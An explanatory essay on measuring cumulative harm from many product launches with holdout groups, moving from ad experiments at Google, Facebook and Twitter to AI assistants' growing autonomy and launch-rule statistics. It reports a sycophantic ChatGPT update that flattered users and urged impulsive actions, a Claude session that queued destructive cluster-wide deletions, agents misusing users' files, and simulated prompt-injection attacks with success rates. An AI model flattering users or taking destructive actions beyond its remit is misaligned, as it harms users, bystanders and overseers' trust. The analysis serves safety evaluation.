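Google's research on search ads found that users who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, while those who see good ones become more likely to click. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe experiments that each tested one change to the ads, usually for about three months.

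Running an ordinary A/B test for longer was not enough to measure this learning. The direct effect of a change on clicks also varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine, and these variations can be larger than the effect of learning. Google therefore used two designs in which the groups being compared see the same ads:

- After the three months, both groups receive the same ads again. Any remaining difference in their behaviour must come from what they experienced before.
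- During the three months, Google also shows the changed ads to a new random group each day. These users have seen the normal ads on almost all other days. If they behave differently from the users who have had the changed ads all along, the difference shows what the long-term users have learned.

The second design gives results while the experiment is still running. Google used it on ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Users' tendency to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. If half of that shift took six weeks to appear, for example, a two-week test would capture only about a fifth of it.

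Because of these findings, Google began in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking when choosing which ads to show. It also cut the number of search ads on smartphones, where it saw strong long-term effects, by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, although short tests might have suggested that more ads would bring in more money. In the research paper behind the article, *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute the changes in clicking to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to.

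These results are good evidence that short tests can miss gradual harm, but they come from Google's own staff and concern clicks on ads, only an indirect measure of harm to users. The first design also detects only changes in behaviour that outlast the feature. If a feature causes complaints that stop as soon as Google switches it off, the final comparison will not detect them.

Another problem is that Google assigned cookies, not people, to the groups. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser to recognise a returning visitor. People delete cookies and use several browsers or devices, so one person can appear as several users. In the Microsoft paper *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) list unstable cookies among the main problems of long tests, along with survivorship bias, selection bias and misleading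 trends. They warn that these problems can influence the results more than the real difference between the groups does.

Suppose 10% of a website's users lose their cookies each month, and the website randomly assigns each new cookie to a group. After a year, only 28% of users will still have their original cookie. If the holdout gets 1% of cookies, about 70% of the people in it will have had the new product at some point. The comparison will still detect a harm that the new product causes immediately, because people in the holdout currently have the old one. But it will underestimate a harm that builds up over months of use, because most people in the holdout will have been exposed to that harm too.

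The company could analyse only the cookies that survived the whole year. These belong to people who rarely delete cookies, and Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* explains that such people become less representative of all users as a test goes on. Assigning people by account is better, if they log in. Google instead compared the groups before each experiment, when both had the same ads, to make sure they behaved alike. It also checked that larger changes to the ads had larger effects, and that no effect appeared where none was expected. These checks make it unlikely that lost cookies produced the results, but they can't show how people who often deleted their cookies reacted.

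### Facebook's users without ads and unequal departure

Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random group of users. It assigns people to this group when they sign up, so they have never seen the normal number of ads. In 2022, the group contained 0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people. This holdback tests a single policy and is one of the longest that any company has described publicly.

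Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used the group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. In March and April 2022, they surveyed 39,717 people who saw ads and 13,449 who didn't, across 13 countries. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a randomly chosen sum, which ranged from $5 to $100 in the United States. Some participants later received a real offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

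The typical user without ads valued a month of Facebook at $31.95, and the typical user with ads at $31.04. The difference was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25, so ads might have had no effect on the value or might have lowered it by almost 10%. The survey had 80% power to detect a difference of $3.18. There was also no significant difference among heavy users, long-standing users or people in any of the regions studied.

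Whether ads appeared harmful depended heavily on the metric. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them, so a company that used time spent as a guardrail metric would have detected a clear harm, but the survey found none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that ads may lead people to other websites, which would make time spent a poor measure of how users benefit.

The study compares the normal number of ads with almost none, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if Facebook showed twice as many. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and several of its authors worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company.

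Other experiments on ads have had different results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one in which the music service Pandora varied the number of audio ads for 21 months. People who heard more ads listened less, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have suggested. They also cite one at a search engine, where people who saw fewer ads were less satisfied with the service.

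The Facebook survey included only people who had used the service in the past 30 days. If ads had driven away the people who disliked them most, the survey would have understated their harm. This survivorship bias can affect any long comparison in which people leave the groups at different rates or for different reasons.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. A holdout and a comparison group with the launched product each start with 20,000 beginners and 80,000 experienced users. With the old product, 3% of beginners and 0.5% of experienced users make a serious complaint each month. The launches raise both rates by a fifth, to 3.6% and 0.6%, and frustrate half the beginners into leaving before the company measures the complaint rate.

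| Group | Beginners still active | Experienced users still active | Complaints per month | Complaint rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Holdout | 20,000 | 80,000 | 1,000 | 1.00% |
| Launched product, if nobody left | 20,000 | 80,000 | 1,200 | 1.20% |
| Launched product, after half the beginners left | 10,000 | 80,000 | 840 | 0.93% |

The launches made complaints 20% more common among users of each type, but the company measures a 7% fall. Larger groups would only make the company more confident in this false improvement.

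A common remedy is to divide by everyone originally assigned to the group, including those who left. That protects many comparisons, but here it makes the error worse, because people who have left can't complain. The rate would be 840 complaints from 100,000 people, or 0.84%. The company should therefore treat leaving as a separate outcome. In the example, the loss of 10,000 users would be much easier to detect than the change in complaints.

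If the company recorded who was a beginner when the holdout began, it can also calculate the complaint rate separately for beginners and experienced users, then weight the two rates by each group's original share of users. This gives the correct rates, 1.2% for the launched product and 1.0% for the holdout. But the method works only if the beginners who left would have complained as often as those who stayed. If the most frustrated beginners left first, the corrected rate would still be too low.

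Even if equal numbers of users leave each group, the comparison may not be fair. Suppose 10,000 experienced users leave the holdout because they miss the new features, while 10,000 beginners leave the other group. Both groups will still have 90,000 users, but they will no longer have the same mix of experienced users and beginners.

### Twitter's ranked timeline and leakage between groups

In 2016, Twitter began using machine learning to select and rank the posts on users' home timelines. It kept 1% of users worldwide on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million accounts active each day, with a random 4% of the other users.

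The study compared how widely posts from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries were seen on ranked and unranked timelines between April 1 and August 15, 2020. An amplification of 0% means that a group's posts reached the same share of users on both timelines, and 100% means they reached twice the share on ranked ones.

In six of the countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party significantly more than the largest left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Germany, the difference was not significant. The researchers also found no significant link between party and amplification among individual politicians. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country.

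Among American news sources, the results depended partly on which of two political bias ratings the researchers used. They did not examine whether any of these differences harmed users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a later study that did not use Twitter's holdback, comes closer to measuring harm. It compared how readers said they felt after reading posts chosen to maximise engagement and after reading the newest posts from the same kind of timeline. The algorithm's posts made readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier and worsened their feelings towards political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations.

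Twitter kept changing the policy it withheld from the holdback group, using differences between the groups to improve its ranking. By 2020, the comparison therefore included the effects of both the original switch and four years of adjustments, which the holdback alone can't separate. Because Twitter used the holdback to guide those adjustments, the holdback is also a less independent check.

A bigger problem is leakage, where a change affects people in the holdout through other users. People with the old timeline still followed people with the ranked one, so they saw posts that others had shared because of ranking. Huszár and colleagues therefore think the experiment cannot give an unbiased estimate of ranking's full effect. They expect their figures to be too low, because leakage tends to make the groups more alike.

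Leakage can hide accumulated harm in the same way. In the running example, 88 launches add 1.76 percentage points to the complaint rate. Suppose a quarter of this harm comes from what other users do with the new features, such as sending more unwanted messages. People in the holdout receive those messages too, so their complaint rate rises by 0.44 points. The comparison then shows only 1.32 points of harm.

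When users compete, leakage can instead make launches look too good. If a travel site's new features help people find the last rooms in a hotel faster, people in the holdout will get fewer of those rooms. The features will seem to increase bookings, even if the hotel fills the same number of rooms as before.

A holdout can also distort ordinary tests. Some features work only if both people in a conversation have them, so nobody can use them with a person in the holdout. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* shows that this weakens the treatment in every test in proportion to the size of the holdout. With 5% of users held out, users in a small test of such a feature get only 95% of the exposure they would otherwise have. The paper offers a correction.

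To reduce leakage, a company can hold out groups of people who interact mainly with each other, such as all users in one region. This makes the comparison less precise, because there are fewer groups than individual users and people in the same region tend to behave alike. Some leakage also remains, since people still have contacts outside their group.

### Has harm built up unnoticed?

To show that hidden harm has accumulated, a company would have to compare users who got many launches with users who got none, find that the launches together made users worse off, and show that the individual tests had missed it. Spotify says it has seen this happen, but outsiders can't check the claim. LinkedIn's holdout revealed harm from a large set of changes, but it is unclear whether individual tests had missed it. At Google and Pandora, the harm that short tests missed or underestimated came from single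 policies. The public evidence from holdouts shows that accumulated hidden harm is possible, but not that it is common.

The evidence for overstated benefits is stronger, although it comes from corrections to past tests, not from holdouts. At Amazon, correcting for the winner's curse reduced the estimated total benefit on a success metric by nearly 60%. But a company can overestimate an improvement without making anyone worse off. In theory, the same bias also hides harm on guardrail metrics, but none of the holdout results above measures how much harm it has hidden.

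The lack of published cases is not very reassuring, because companies have little reason to announce that half a year of launches made their product worse, and may fix the problem without mentioning it. The metrics in the published studies, such as page views, time spent and clicks, would also miss many serious harms. The best measurements of small harms adding up come from Meta's search for regressions on its servers, which did not use a holdout.

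Selective publication can also exaggerate the problem. *SQR* reports that most long-term holdbacks ended without any finding, so the published ones are probably unusual. A company that runs many holdouts and checks many metrics in each will sometimes find an apparent harm by chance. The evidence would be better if companies published the guardrail results of all their holdouts over a fixed period, along with the summed results for the same metrics from the individual tests.

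## Can the combined risk of an AI assistant's growing autonomy be measured?

A holdout measures the total effect of many launches only on the metrics a company records, and only while the company can keep the old product running. Both conditions are harder to meet for an AI assistant than for a website. The best-documented failure, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, shows how a company can combine several promising changes into a worse product that still passes its A/B test, although that failure did not involve autonomy.

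### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI often tests small adjustments to a model's training separately and then combines them into one update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model, combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model for good answers during training.

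OpenAI got mixed results when it checked the combined model:

- Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, add that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.
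- Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, thought it felt slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to flatter users and keep them talking.

OpenAI based its decision on the positive user results and completed the launch on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please them rather than give honest advice. OpenAI acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

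Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the earlier version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Comparing the April model only with the March one would therefore have understated how sycophantic ChatGPT had become.

### Three possible explanations

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to sycophancy once combined. Each change may have made the model slightly more sycophantic, by too little for its own test to detect, or the changes may have been harmful only together. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The harm may also have been large enough to detect, but no metric measured it.

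To tell whether harm comes from several small harms or from a harmful combination, OpenAI would have to measure sycophancy in the old model, in the old model with each change alone, and in the model with all the changes. Suppose the old model flatters people in 10% of test conversations and a model with three changes does so in 19%. If each change alone raises the rate to 13%, three small harms have added up. If each change alone leaves it at 10%, the harm comes from the combination.

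OpenAI's account includes no such figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked. If so, one change may have done most of the harm, and the case would be a poor example of harm adding up across many changes.

The evidence is strongest for harm that goes undetected because no metric measures it. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. A larger test would not have helped. If people came back more often because they enjoyed the flattery, the harm counted as an improvement, and testing on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in that result.

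The update might also have passed a holdout test with the same metrics, since the combined model had already passed its own A/B test. Over several months, the holdout might have shown people growing tired of the flattery, but it would not have detected harm to people who kept coming back because of the flattery.

OpenAI had enough users to detect even rare harm, if it had used a suitable metric. Later in 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a 10% rise in a rate that low takes about 2.3 million users in each group, or 0.3% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress when the update launched.

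In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the launch. He argues that the company had made its training more complex without expanding its evaluations to match. Features such as memory widen this gap because the assistant then behaves differently for each user, so the company would have to invent test users who cover the whole range of normal use.

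### Coding assistants that seemed to get worse

A later case involved several separate launches. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Result of testing before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session | March 26 to April 10 | Tests missed a bug that repeated the deletion at every later step |
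| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | No loss of quality |

Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problem.

However, the changes did not accumulate like the 88 launches in the running example. Two of them overlapped for 12 days, and the third began only after Anthropic had reversed both. The cut in reasoning was a deliberate trade-off, and the deletion was a bug.

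Of the three changes, only the instruction to write less resembles a small harm that testing missed. It had caused no measurable loss in several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic later removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The instruction harmed the quality of the work, and none of the changes gave the assistant more autonomy.

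OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its own coding assistant, Codex, the year before. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) found no single large cause and suspected a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller problems. The main product metrics had shown no sign of a problem, and older versions of the program did no better on the same evaluations.

But people had also begun to use Codex differently. In a growing share of sessions, Codex summarised the conversation and continued from the summary, and it performed worse after each summary. So users can get worse results even if the product does equally well on a fixed set of tasks.

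### How far autonomy has grown

The most detailed public data on autonomy come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with its models. A turn is the time Claude Code works before stopping. The increase mentioned earlier, from under 25 to over 45 minutes, applies only to the longest 0.1% of turns, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. A metric that averages over all users could easily miss a risk that grows mainly in these rare, long turns.

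Users also allow more autonomy as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users still supervise it, since they interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic estimates that 73% of actions by agents that other companies build on its models involve a human in some way, and that 0.8% are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions from limited context and sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was.

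When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked for approval by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a switch to auto mode as the default for individual subscribers and teams from August 14, 2026. In this mode, an automatic check replaces most approval requests and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. Many users had already stopped approving each step, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

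Some of this growth came from users' own choices. People in a holdout would make similar choices if the old product let them, so comparing them with everyone else would not measure this part of the growth.

### Why the risks may multiply

An assistant does damage only if it takes a wrong action, nobody catches the mistake, and its permissions allow the damage. The risk of a single action is therefore

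risk = P(wrong action) × P(nobody catches it) × P(permissions allow the damage)

where each probability after the first applies to the cases that remain. For example, the second is the share of wrong actions that nobody catches, which may differ from the share of all actions that nobody checks.

If ten launches each raise one of these factors by 10%, the risk becomes 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as large, whichever factors they affect. Adding the ten increases together would give only a doubling. The tenth launch adds more than twice as much risk as the first, because it multiplies a risk that the first nine have already raised.

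The telescoping sum still gives the right total if the company tests the features one after another and adds up the absolute increases. But the individual increases would be very hard to detect. If the failure originally affects 1 user in 100,000, a test would need about 160 million users in each group to detect a 10% rise.

The factors can't grow forever, because no probability can exceed 100%. Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which one request for approval showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers approved it 86% of the time. If real users are equally inattentive, this factor can rise by at most 16%.

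Auto mode missed 11% of the same commands. Replacing human approval with the automatic check would therefore have reduced this factor almost eightfold, so a feature that gives an assistant more autonomy can also make it safer. The comparison may be unfair to human reviewers, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose.

One launch can change several factors. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests for approval. A feature that makes an assistant take more actions and ask for approval of each one creates more chances for error and probably makes users less careful.

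Removing routine requests might have the opposite effect. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. This may mean users read plans more carefully, although plans may also be wrong more often.

The experiment needed only about a thousand people because researchers planted the error instead of waiting for a real one. A company could measure the other factors in similar ways and multiply the results, but it would have to measure them under matching conditions. For example, using a catch rate from short sessions would underestimate the risk in long ones.

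### Failures per action, per task or per user

Even a correct count of failures can mislead if the company divides it by the wrong number. If an assistant fails half as often per action, but each user has it do four times as much, the number of failures per user doubles.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actions per user per month | 100 | 400 |
| Failures per 10,000 actions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failures per 100 users per month | 1 | 2 |

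If an assistant takes four times as many actions per user but fails half as often per action, an engineer who tracks failures per action will report that the risk has halved, while the average user experiences twice as many failures. If the number of users also doubles, total failures quadruple.

Failures per user is the better measure of accumulated harm, but it leaves out the benefits. If the assistant completes four times as many tasks with those extra actions, it fails half as often per task, and many users would accept that. But extra actions don't always complete more tasks. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested successive releases of the software around one coding model. The later releases used nearly twice as many tool calls, which are actions such as reading a file or running a command, without solving significantly more tasks. If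 failures per task had stayed the same, failures per tool call would have nearly halved, but users would have been no safer.

Incident counts alone are hard to interpret because use of coding agents is growing quickly. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing users' files, which shows that such failures happen but not how often per user or per task.

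No company appears to have published a randomised holdout of agent permissions. The closest thing is Anthropic's comparison of real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

These percentages apply only to sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as sessions where users approved each action, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. Anthropic also doesn't say it assigned users to the two modes at random, so people who approved each action may have been doing riskier work. Because auto mode allows longer runs, comparing harm per session may give a different result from comparing it per user.

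### What to hold back

Random assignment would solve some of these problems, but the company would have to decide which parts of the old product the holdout keeps. The simplest choice is to give everyone the current model and have the holdout keep the old permissions, for example more confirmations and no access to messages or payments, because permissions are largely settings. This comparison measures the effect of the added permissions with today's model, but it leaves out any risk from the model's own growing independence, because both groups have the same model.

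The holdout also pairs the current model with the old permission rules, a combination that never existed as a product. If the current model takes four times as many actions as the old one, the old rules may produce four times as many requests for approval. Users may then approve the requests without reading them, or turn them off. Anthropic reports that constant requests had pushed engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely. If people in the holdout bypass the checks in a quarter of their sessions, the measured effect of the permissions could shrink by about a quarter. Excluding those people would make the groups less comparable, since they probably differ from people who keep the checks on.

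The effect of a permission also depends on the model. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, ran 72 simulated attacks ten times each against several coding assistants. The attacks hid malicious instructions in material the assistant would read, such as a web page. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 5.8% of the time when an automatic check was applied to the model's actions and 19% of the time when it had full access. For Anthropic's latest models, the figures were 0% and 0.09%.

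These results may not show which product is safer now, because Anthropic published them about a competitor and OpenAI has since updated its check. But they suggest that a permission holdout's result may no longer apply after the next model release.

Holding back the model and the permissions together would measure their total effect. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that coding agents' behavior depends on both the model generation and the software around the model, so the company would have to keep old versions of both. This is difficult because companies retire old models and constantly update the software. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five open-source coding agents had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. At the highest rate, a half-year holdout would fall nearly 470 releases behind.

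OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). In May, OpenAI announced that it would also retire o3 and GPT-4.5. People who still use an old model chose to stay with it, so they can't substitute for a holdout. Many of GPT-4o's users liked its personality and found the newer model cold.

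Keeping a holdout group on an old model may also deprive those people of safety improvements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Shorter holdouts would reduce this problem. At the end of each quarter, while it still runs both models, a company could compare the complete product with the version from the start of the quarter, then add up the quarterly differences. But a quarter may be too short to detect rare failures or harm that builds up slowly.

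### Testing features in all combinations

A company can find out which features are dangerous together by switching each one on or off at random for each user. Three features give eight versions of the product, and ten give 1,024. Not every version needs many users, because a feature's effect is the average difference between users who have it and users who don't.

Measuring an interaction between two features, meaning how much one changes the effect of the other, takes four times as many users as measuring a single feature's effect with the same precision. An interaction among three features takes 16 times as many. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so if all these interactions were tested at the 5% level, about eight would look significant by chance.

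The calculation can be simpler if risks multiply. Suppose a feature raises the failure rate by 10% whether or not the user has the other features. The company can then estimate one ratio for each feature and multiply them to get the total, without estimating each interaction. It would still have to check that the ratios stay the same across combinations, and it would seldom have enough data to do so for rare failures.

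The design suits features that are ready at the same time and work independently. If one feature depends on another, some combinations don't exist. In a live test, some users would get the most dangerous combination before anyone knew it was dangerous. For training changes like those in the GPT-4o update, a company could instead train all eight models and compare them in offline evaluations, which takes more computing but puts no users at risk.

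### Old and new versions on the same simulated tasks

A company can also run the complete old and new versions on identical tasks in a simulated environment. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did something similar with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Each release attempted the same 50 programming tasks twice, for 3,500 runs in all. The researchers ran the underlying model on their own server to keep it the same throughout, so any difference in results beyond chance had to come from the software around it.

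The researchers traced specific losses of quality to software changes, all of which had passed the project's automatic checks. The study measured solved tasks and computing costs, not harm. To study autonomy, a company would also vary the model and the permissions, and count dangerous actions.

This design can measure the combined effect of the model, the software and the permissions on the assistant's behaviour. Both versions are given the same tasks, so differences between users don't add noise. The company can plant situations where a careless assistant would do damage, and it can include a retired model if it has kept a copy.

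But rare failures are hard to measure in simulations. If an assistant completed 3,500 independent runs without a single dangerous action, its true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,200. Planting dangers in the simulations makes failures more frequent, but the company then has to estimate how often such situations occur in real use.

Simulations also can't show how people react, such as whether users stop reading requests for approval or start giving the assistant harder work. Evaluations missed a problem with Codex, whose newer versions did as well as older ones in testing while a growing share of real sessions relied on summaries that lowered its performance. A permission holdout could fill part of this gap because it involves real users. A company could use simulations to compare complete versions and the holdout to measure how people supervise the current one.

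### Harm to people outside the experiment

An assistant with access to messages, money or shared files can harm people who never used it, for example by sending private information to the wrong person or deleting a colleague's work. Some of the victims will be in the holdout, and others won't be users at all. If the company counts each failure in the victim's group, harm to people in the holdout shrinks the measured difference between the groups. If the victims are a random mix of users, the comparison will show no harm.

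The company should therefore count each failure in the test group of the user whose assistant caused it. That user's own complaints may reveal little of the damage. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If they had run, one user's session could have destroyed many people's work, and a metric based on complaints per user might have recorded a single complaint.

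Tracing harm back to its source requires records that companies don't always have. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code. For agents that other companies build on its models, it sees individual actions but can't reliably link them into sessions, and it often can't tell whether an action had real consequences. In a simulation, researchers can see every consequence for the bystanders the designers included, but not for anyone they left out.

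## Which launch rules keep the total harm within a limit?

A company can try to limit the total harm by making every launch pass a stricter test, or by measuring the total and halting launches before it gets too high. A stricter test stops a harmful feature before it reaches all users. But if there are many launches and the limit is tight, each test needs more users than most companies have. Measuring the total takes far fewer users, but some of the harm has already happened by the time the company measures it.

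### Requiring evidence that the harm is small

Under the rule "launch unless the harm is significant", a feature launches whenever the data are unclear. A non-inferiority test blocks the launch unless the data show that the harm is below a chosen margin. In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, recommends non-inferiority tests as the better protection. He says many teams there start by checking only for significant harm, but almost all use non-inferiority tests within a year. In his view, the main benefit is that choosing a margin forces a team to decide how much of one metric it would give up to improve another.

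Spotify combines both kinds of test. Under its rule, described in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, a team should launch a feature only if

- at least one success metric improves significantly,
- every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test,
- no metric gets significantly worse, and
- no check finds a fault in the experiment itself.

Suppose the company in the running example sets a margin of 0.05 percentage points for complaints. At the 5% level, a feature passes the non-inferiority test if its estimated harm plus 1.645 standard errors is below 0.05 points. The table shows the expected total increase in the complaint rate, in percentage points, from 100 features that would each add 0.02 points.

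| Users per group | Test for significant harm only | Non-inferiority test only | Both tests | Harmless features that pass both |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 1.77 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 30% |
| 490,000 | 1.48 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 80% |
| 4.9 million | 0.13 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 95% |

With small A/B tests, the non-inferiority test blocks most of the harm, but also most of the harmless features. With very large A/B tests, it passes nearly all the harmful features, because there is enough data to show that their harm of 0.02 is below the margin of 0.05. The test for significant harm then blocks them, so Spotify's rule needs both tests.

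### Several guardrails at once

A feature with several success metrics has several chances to look good by luck, so Spotify makes each success test stricter to keep the overall chance of a false success at the intended level. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* shows that guardrail metrics don't need this correction. A feature has to pass all of them, so adding another can't make it easier for a harmful feature to launch.

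Extra guardrails make it harder for a good feature to launch. If a harmless feature has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrail tests, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time. Spotify corrects for this by planning each test for higher power. The chance of failing at least one test is never more than the sum of the chances of failing each one, so with ten guardrails and one success metric, limiting each chance to 20%/11, or 1.8%, keeps the total at or below 20%. In the running example, this raises the number of users needed per group from 490,000 to about 1.1 million.

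These corrections control the chance of a wrong decision about one feature. They don't limit the harm from many correct decisions.

### Why margins add up

If 100 launches each add just under 0.05 percentage points to the complaint rate, each is within the margin, but together they raise the rate from 1% to almost 6%. When the margin is relative, the losses compound. Schultzberg gives the example of a team that accepts a fall in sales of up to 1%. If 100 launches each lowered sales by 1%, sales would fall by 63% in total.

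Few features this close to the margin would pass Spotify's rule. With both tests at the 5% level, 100 tested features would add at most about 1.3 points of harm on average, no matter how harmful the features are or how large the tests are. But this maximum grows in proportion to the number of features tested, so 1,000 features could add about 13 points.

Retesting weakens the rule further. With 100,000 users per group, a feature that adds 0.02 points has a 17% chance of passing the non-inferiority test. If the team keeps adjusting the feature without making it less harmful, the feature has about a 50% chance of passing within four attempts.

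### Dividing a fixed limit among launches

The obvious solution is to set a limit for the total and give each launch an equal share of it. If the complaint rate may rise by at most L over N launches, each margin is L/N. For a harmless feature to pass 80% of the time, the margin has to be about 2.49 standard errors, of which 1.645 are for the 5% test and 0.84 for the power. The standard error is σ√(2/n), so the number of users needed per group is

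n = 2 × 2.49² × σ² × N² / L²

where σ² is 0.01 × 0.99 for the complaint rate. The number of users in each test grows with the square of the number of launches. With a limit of 0.5 points and 100 launches, each margin is 0.005 points and each group needs about 49 million users. A single test would therefore need 98 million users, almost twice as many as the service has.

Giving each feature an equal share of the limit is stricter than necessary if the company only wants the total to stay within the limit on average. A feature whose true harm equals its margin passes only 5% of the time, so most of the limit goes unused. With 100 tested features, a margin of about 0.028 points would be enough, and each group would need about 1.5 million users. But the required group size also grows with the square of the number of features.

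Checking the total harm directly requires far fewer users. The company could correct its test estimates for the winner's curse and add them up, or compare a holdout group with everyone else. The table gives the number of users needed to show that the total is below 0.5 points, with 80% power if the launches are harmless.

| Launches | Separate margins, users per group in each test | Sum of all tests, users per group in each test | Holdout, users in total |
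|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 490,000 | 49,000 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 49 million | 490,000 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 billion | 4.9 million | 2,400 |

The figures for the sum are minimums, because correcting for the winner's curse adds noise. The holdout figure is also optimistic. If the launches had really added 0.25 points, the holdout would need four times as many users to show that the total was below 0.5, though that is still fewer than 10,000 people.

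### Stopping before the total reaches the limit

A company can use a holdout to decide when to stop launching features, although the holdout can't prevent the harm it measures. The company would launch new features only as long as the holdout shows that the total harm is below the limit. Frequent checks don't weaken this rule, because launches continue only if every check passes.

With 100,000 people in the holdout, the margin of error for a one-sided check is about 0.05 points. In the running example, the company would stop at an estimated harm of about 0.45 points, after about 22 launches instead of 88. By then, more than 200,000 extra people would have a serious complaint every month. The company would have to remove or repair some of the features before launching more.

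Delayed harm can still push the total over the limit. If complaints appear three months after a launch and the company launches 22 features a quarter, another 0.44 points of harm may not have shown up yet when it stops launching. It would have to stop at a lower total to leave room for this.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical researchers have the same problem, which they call biocreep, when they test a new drug against an existing one. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next trial, so effectiveness declines over time. Similarly, a harmful launch becomes part of the control version in the next A/B test.

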